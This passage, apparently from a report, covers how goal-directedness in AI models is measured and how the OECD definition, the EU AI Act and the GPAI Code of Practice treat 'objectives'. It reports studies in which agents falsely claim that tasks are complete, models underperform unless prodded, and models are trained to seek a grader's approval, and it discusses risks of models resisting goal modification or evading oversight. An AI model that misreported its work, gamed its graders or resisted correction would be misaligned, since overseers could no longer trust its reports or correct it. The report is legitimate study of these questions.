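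The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish promptly might well pursue that aim by measuring each block once, so a low score can come from a competing goal as well as from a lack of effort. A high score shows that the model uses most of its ability to pursue a goal it is given, but not whether it has a standing goal.

### Newer models

These eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues queried them in March and April 2025, and left out reasoning models because those often made up the environment's replies. Later studies have used different tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

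Some newer models still do less than they can unless someone asks for more. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. When they added a passage stressing the importance of the competition and how well the entry had to do, quality improved in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Entries written with the passage won 77% of decided comparisons. Some of the change was in length and vocabulary, but arguments also went deeper and translations read more naturally.

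Results from agents on long tasks are harder to interpret. *BABA-Bench* (2026) has AI agents act on behalf of patients, with up to 150 actions for each case. Most unfinished runs ended because the agent stopped, not because it ran out of actions, and agents often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't. When the researchers gave the agents a verified route through the case, the pass rate rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. So these two models could usually follow a route, and their main difficulty was finding one. To learn whether they couldn't find it or didn't persist in looking, researchers would have to test route-finding alone, as Everitt and colleagues tested measuring.

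In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, mostly from 2024, to rate their motivation to do a task from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable when the researchers repeated the question, and they correlated modestly with the quality of the work, at about 0.33 to 0.41. The correlation doesn't separate ability from effort, though, because models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion, which they would do badly however hard they tried.

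Their experiment with prompts is more informative because it kept the task the same. Telling models that the task was meaningless or futile reliably made their work worse, while encouragement, threats and promises of money had uneven effects. But the futility prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", so a model that put in less effort may have been following the prompt.

### Goals that a model brings to the task

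Zhou and Ackerman also tested for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. Earlier research had found that language models choose consistently between outcomes, and that their choices show some preferences their developers never intended, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above others. If these preferences work like goals, a model should write a better essay when winning would bring about an outcome it prefers.

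Researchers first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices on average. The researchers then attached a highly ranked outcome to one prompt and a low-ranked outcome to an otherwise identical one. Entries written for the highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

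The passage about effort improved the models' work, so they were capable of doing better. They also responded to what winning would lead to, at least when the cause was harmful. The best explanation seems to be that a model can rank outcomes consistently without that ranking being a goal that guides its other behaviour. This is evidence against inferring standing goals from models' questionnaire choices, though it comes only from writing tasks and promises that a model might not believe.

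Letting a model set its own targets may not reveal much about its goals either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let five models choose what to learn next. Most of them chose easy goals and repeated their previous choice more often than people did. Most also favoured whichever goal was listed first, which is poor evidence that they wanted that goal.

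### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Some researchers measure goal pursuit without estimating ability. They measure how well they can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a goal, which is a quantitative version of Dennett's intentional stance.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* heads for a goal, possibly with mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

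$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}}$$

where each $M$ is the probability that this kind of explanation gives to the observed moves.

They tried it on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one. In another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, so a system can count as an agent even when it pursues its goal inefficiently.

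MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a score in place of a yes-or-no question. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random chance does. For a single decision with $|A|$ possible actions and a utility function $U$, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right]$$

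Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $\pi_\beta$ is a hypothetical policy that picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. When $\beta$ is zero, $\pi_\beta$ acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The formula uses the $\beta$ for which $\pi_\beta$ best predicts the system's actions.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best $\pi_\beta$ also goes towards it 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2$, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always runs away, because $\beta$ can be negative.

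Everitt, who worked on this measure too, later objected with his colleagues that such approaches ignore differences in capability. A few imaginary mice that find the cheese by smell show why this matters:

| Mouse | Reaches the cheese | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect nose, always follows it | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Perfect nose, follows it 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Nose that is right 80% of the time, always follows it | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
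| Perfect nose, chooses at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The third mouse is as determined as the first, but MEG gives it the same score as the half-hearted second mouse. GD gives the right answer, but only because we know how well each mouse can smell.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on which variables a researcher measures. Any policy without randomness is perfectly directed at taking exactly the actions it takes, like Shah's twitching robot. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model by the text it outputs. If a system follows instructions, the researcher has to include the instruction among the variables. A route planner seems to have no particular goal if we record only where the cars end up, but its goal is obvious once we also record the addresses people typed.

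One of their theorems concerns standing goals. If a system can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. Researchers looking for a long-range goal can therefore start with short-range behaviour. The converse doesn't hold, so a system with a high score for tomorrow's state may not be pursuing any goal for next week.

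### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard think that the dependence on a researcher's choices is unavoidable. A single run through the grid can't show whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, or whether it would still go if it couldn't eat the cheese until tomorrow. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path does equally well, so a mouse desperately searching for cheese scores zero, just like one that doesn't care. With two mice competing for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to do. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that taking ability into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help with some of these puzzles, but they conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system.

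Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and one of their results shows how much it can depend on the observer's assumptions. The triangle first seemed to head for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. If the observer allows for agents that occasionally change goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent, but if the observer considers only agents with one fixed goal, the odds are about a trillion to one that it is a device.

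Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number can establish what goal a system has, but tests can rule out some descriptions of that goal. If people disagree about whether a mouse wants cheese or just wants to stop being hungry, they can offer it bread and see what it does. For arguments about risk, the important rival descriptions are ones like "finish the task" and "finish the task unless somebody says stop". An evaluator can tell these apart by pressing "cancel", as in the blocked-plan test. Some rival descriptions will always remain because nobody can test every situation.

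### Looking inside the model

A model may also take a wrong turn because it is mistaken about where things are. To distinguish such mistakes from not pursuing the goal, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text.

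The model chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) and 79% of the time on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training had made it tend towards something outside its instructions, though this could be a habit rather than a goal.

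They then trained a *probe*, a small neural network that predicts what is in each square of the maze from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time, and its prediction of the goal's location was usually within two squares. They used these predictions to reconstruct the model's own map of the maze. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the map, which suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate map rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

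The 58% probably overstates this, because some wrong moves will fit a wrong map by chance. The real maze also accounted for about 87% of the model's moves, more than the reconstructed map did. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced a blurred map to a single best guess for each position. When they allowed several likely positions for the model and the goal, the map accounted for more moves than the real maze did.

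The model's activity also contained some information about its plans. A second probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about it, compared with 42% before the reasoning. The best accuracy for predicting five moves in a row was 7%, though guessing would succeed only 0.1% of the time.

Finding a map in a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. A more convincing test would be to move the goal on the internal map alone and see whether the model heads for the new square.

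The goal in these mazes also came from the prompt. To look for a standing goal in the same way, researchers would need to train a probe on models they already know have one. The versions of gpt-oss-120b that Højmark and colleagues trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership might be good models to start with.

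## Objectives in the OECD and EU definitions of an AI system

Many legal definitions of AI mention objectives. The wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that adopted AI principles in May 2019. The 2019 text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This is close to a pure statement of the ability reading, and it covers a route planner even when the planner is idle.

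In November 2023 the OECD member countries revised their definition. Under the new wording, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The revision removed "can", "given" and "human-defined" from this part of the definition. The definition no longer specifies where the objectives come from, so it is easier to read as describing a system with goals of its own.

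### Why "human-defined" disappeared

*Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, published by the OECD, says that the edit reflects a scientific consensus. The paper gives its authors' views, not those of the member countries. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly into the system. It can be implicit in a set of rules that people specify, or in a system that can learn new objectives. The countries also wanted the definition to cover generative AI, and to be close enough to the laws then under discussion in the European Union and Japan that governments could share it.

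The explanation gives two examples of implicit objectives. Engineers program a self-driving system to obey traffic rules, but the system doesn't "know" its implicit objective of protecting lives. Nobody explicitly programmed ChatGPT's objectives, which it acquired partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback.

These examples are nearly opposites. The engineers want the car to protect lives, but this aim appears nowhere in its program. ChatGPT's objectives are supposed to be in the trained model, and its engineers may not know what they are. Only the second kind of objective could be the system's own goal, but the word "implicit" covers both.

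The OECD (2024) followed up in March 2024 with an *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system*. Its main points appear in the OECD's *What is AI?*, including four categories of objective that may overlap. The last column below adds whose objective each one seems to be:

| Category | Example | Whose objective |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and human-defined | A planning algorithm or game-playing system with an objective function in its code | The developer's |
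| Implicit in rules | A driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop" | The developer's |
| Implicit in training data | A language model trained to imitate how people write | Possibly the trained system's |
| Not fully known in advance | A recommender system that gradually learns what a user likes | The user's |

The memorandum says that in the third category, the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data". It also says that people can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who started its development, although some systems develop implicit sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. This seems historically true, but tracing an objective to a person doesn't show that the person wanted it. We can trace the CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin to the people who put the coin at the end of every training level, but none of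 them intended it.

### Where lawmakers copied the phrase

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adopted the new wording almost unchanged. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment and, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

Several US states also borrowed the phrase. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 both cover systems that infer how to generate outputs "for any explicit or implicit objective". California's 2024 definition covers systems that *can* infer this "for explicit or implicit objectives", restoring the "can" that the OECD had removed. The federal National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 predates the revision, so it refers to "human-defined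 objectives". It's hard to think of a commercial system for which the difference in wording would matter, because even a model with a goal that nobody intended also has objectives that its developers defined.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU Act in July 2026, did not change the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). In the official EU text, the only changes to the Act's list of definitions are a new description of "safety component" and two entries about smaller companies. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also shows the definition unchanged.

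### Objectives and intended purpose

The European Commission approved draft guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward, and implicit objectives as unstated goals that one can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Implicit objectives may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

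The guidelines don't specify how to deduce an objective from behaviour. Without some restriction, any software that does anything counts as having an implicit objective, because every behaviour fits some objective, even that of Shah's twitching robot. The Commission doesn't appear to use objectives to decide which systems the Act covers, but if it did, this would be a serious defect. The guidelines exclude several groups of systems, including basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction, and none of these exclusions depends on a missing objective.

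*Objectives* also differ from *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Commission's example is a company's virtual assistant. Its objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department. Whether the assistant fulfils that purpose also depends on things outside the system, such as how the company fits it into customer service.

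The Commission describes objectives as "internal to the system", but its example is the sort of target a developer would write in a specification before building anything. An assistant could meet that target without representing it, so the example doesn't require the pursuit reading that the word "internal" suggests.

The distinction allows for the more worrying case. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that learned in training to seek a grader's approval. Its intended purpose is to help programmers, while pleasing the grader would be an implicit objective. The Act's definition covers this assistant, but it would also cover one that had learned no such goal.

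Article 3(18) comes closer to the definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected, because it defines a system's performance as its "ability" to achieve its intended purpose. This fits the ability reading, except that it covers one goal instead of many, and that goal is the provider's.

### A thermostat, a spam filter and a waiting chatbot

The Act's definition gives these results for three familiar systems:

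| System | Objective | AI system under the Act? | Acts towards the objective in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with fixed rules | Implicit in the rules: keep the room at about 20 degrees | Almost certainly not | Yes, in a thin sense |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Explicit: few errors on the training emails | Yes | No |
| Chatbot awaiting a prompt | Explicit: predict the next word. Implicit: whatever else training instilled | Yes | Not while it waits |

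The thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. It responds whenever someone opens a window, all winter long. By Lee and McShea's two marks, persistence and plasticity, it is the most goal-directed of the three, yet it is the only one the Act leaves out. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically.

Whether a system legally counts as AI depends mainly on whether it *infers* how to produce its outputs. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) treats inference as the crucial capability, and cites an argument that the Act leaves it unclear whether more complex rule-based systems count. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) cites a commentary on the Act's final text, according to which inference is the only feature that separates AI systems from classical software. A thermostat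 that learned from data when a family usually comes home would therefore have a good chance of counting as AI. One that only predicted tomorrow's temperature from last week's average would not count, because the Commission's guidelines exclude that method.

The thermostat is harder to exclude under the OECD's definition, which is meant to cover simple systems as well as complex ones. The rule "if the room is below 19 degrees, turn on the heating" also has the same form as the memorandum's rule about red lights.

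The Commission uses a spam filter as an example of a system that learns from labelled data. Let $p$ be the probability that the filter gives to a message being spam. A common loss function assigns $-\ln p$ to each training message that is spam, so the loss is about 0.1 if the filter gives a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. Training adjusts the filter to reduce the average loss. Once in use, the filter calculates only $p$. It can't calculate the loss for a new message, because nobody has labelled it. If a user drags a message out of the spam folder, the filter does nothing to put it back. The filter doesn't act on the explicit objective that shaped it. If Butlin is right that purely supervised learning can't produce goals, the filter is an AI system that has an objective but no goal.

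The Act distinguishes between a model and a system. A language model on its own is only a component, but adding a user interface makes it part of an AI system. The Commission counts a system as partly autonomous even if it needs manual input, as long as nobody specifies the exact output. So the chatbot qualifies as an AI system even while it is waiting for input and not computing anything.

The chatbot's objective could be any of several things. The developer trained it to predict the next word and then to earn good ratings. The provider has an intended purpose for it. Training may also have left it with an objective that nobody chose, such as the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. The definition covers the user's goal as *input*, since the OECD gives a user's prompt as an example of input. When someone asks the chatbot to plan a holiday, her goal is part of "the input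 it receives", just as an address is part of a route planner's input.

A chess program has a clear goal, but that does little to settle whether it legally counts as an AI system. The OECD lists game-playing systems among those with explicit objectives, and uses Deep Blue as an example of a system that reasons with knowledge supplied by engineers. The Commission's guidelines exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules, because they class it as a classical heuristic. But they also list search among the techniques that *can* make something an AI system, so a route planner running A* could plausibly fall on either side of the definition.

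### What "for objectives" requires

The phrase "for explicit or implicit objectives" in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act seems to require that a system serve some purpose, as a bread knife does, but not that it pursue one.

The strongest evidence for this reading is that the Commission divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and doesn't require every element of the definition to be present in both. A system can therefore have its objective during training and lack it during use, as the spam filter does. If the definition required a system to pursue an objective during use, it would exclude many of the Commission's examples, including tools that classify images or diagnose diseases.

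Lawyers have complained mostly that the definition is broad and vague. Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) recalls a worry that the first drafts of the Act would cover virtually all software, and finds the final definition still very broad. Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* calls the definition opaque and says the Commission's guidelines make it even less clear. The law firm Freshfields advises companies to review both the explicit and the implicit objectives of their systems, because either can bring a system within the Act's scope. This reads the text correctly, but a company is unlikely to find a system with neither kind of objective, so its lawyers would do better to ask how the system infers.

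Aspen Digital interprets the phrase "explicit or implicit" more sympathetically. It says that some developers train models on written rules or principles, which could be a level of abstraction above objectives, and that the phrase seems to capture this. The phrase does bring such models within the definition, but it also blurs the distinction between rules and goals. Under the Act, a genie with a standing rule of faithfulness and one with a standing goal of faithful service would both have faithfulness as an objective.

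*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) makes a different criticism. It argues that the Act borrows words from psychology and so regulates an intentional, comprehending subject that doesn't exist in current AI. Some of its evidence is weak. It objects that Article 14, which requires human overseers to "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations, describes a relationship between two comprehending minds. But only the overseer has to understand anything, and a law could require the same of a crane operator. The paper's practical concern is more convincing. A company might show that its system behaves consistently and treat that as enough, without fixing the version in use, monitoring for changes in the data or preparing to restore an earlier version.

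"Implicit objectives" would be a better target for this criticism, because the phrase can suggest that a regulator has found goals inside every AI system. Citing the Act as evidence for the missing premise would be a mistake, because even a spam filter has an objective in the legal sense, and nobody expects it to resist deletion.

### Competence and tendency in the rules for general-purpose models

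The Act separately defines general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and that definition doesn't mention objectives. Such a model "displays significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. *Recital 97* says the definition should be based on a model's functional characteristics and kept separate from the definition of AI systems.

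This definition is very close to Legg and Hutter's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, though it doesn't use the word "goals". A model meets it if it can do the tasks, whether or not it would do any of them unasked.

The Act's strictest rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, which it ties to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These rules therefore also depend on what a model can do, regardless of whether it has goals or what they are. This seems a sensible way to decide which models to examine first, since a person can supply the goal and use a capable model to do harm.

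Tendencies appear in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission presents as a way for providers to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains separate lists of possible sources of systemic risk. One list has fourteen *capabilities*, including long-horizon planning, operating autonomously and evading human oversight. Another has ten *propensities*, which the chapter describes as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". The eighth is "'goal-pursuing', harmful resistance to goal modification, or 'power-seeking'". A third list covers *affordances* and other circumstances, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers have to look beyond capabilities.

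Some of the capabilities the Code lists have a matching propensity. For example, it lists the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive as a capability, and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for instance to manipulate or deceive, as a propensity. A model could have the capability without the propensity. The Code is a better guide to this report's question than the definition of an AI system, because a provider who has shown that a model can make long plans still has to consider separately whether it pursues goals.

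The entry on goals is less precise than the distinction between the lists. "Goal-pursuing" could describe a coding agent that retries after an error, as its customers want, or a model that continues after they cancel the task. Resistance to goal modification is a better sign of a standing goal, though even a genie that takes on one task at a time may resist until its current task ends.

The Code also makes it easier to overlook a change in propensity than a change in capability. A provider need not use independent outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to an earlier reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and *know* of no difference in capabilities, propensities or other characteristics that would foreseeably make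 the risk materially greater.

Suppose a developer gives a new model more varied reinforcement learning, and the model has the same benchmark scores as the old one but a stronger tendency to please graders. The benchmarks would show any increase in the abilities they test, but the developer would have no known difference in propensity to report unless somebody had measured reward-seeking in both models. The Code tells providers to leave a wide enough safety margin for missing information and measurement errors, but it's hard to know how wide that margin should be for a tendency that nobody has measured.
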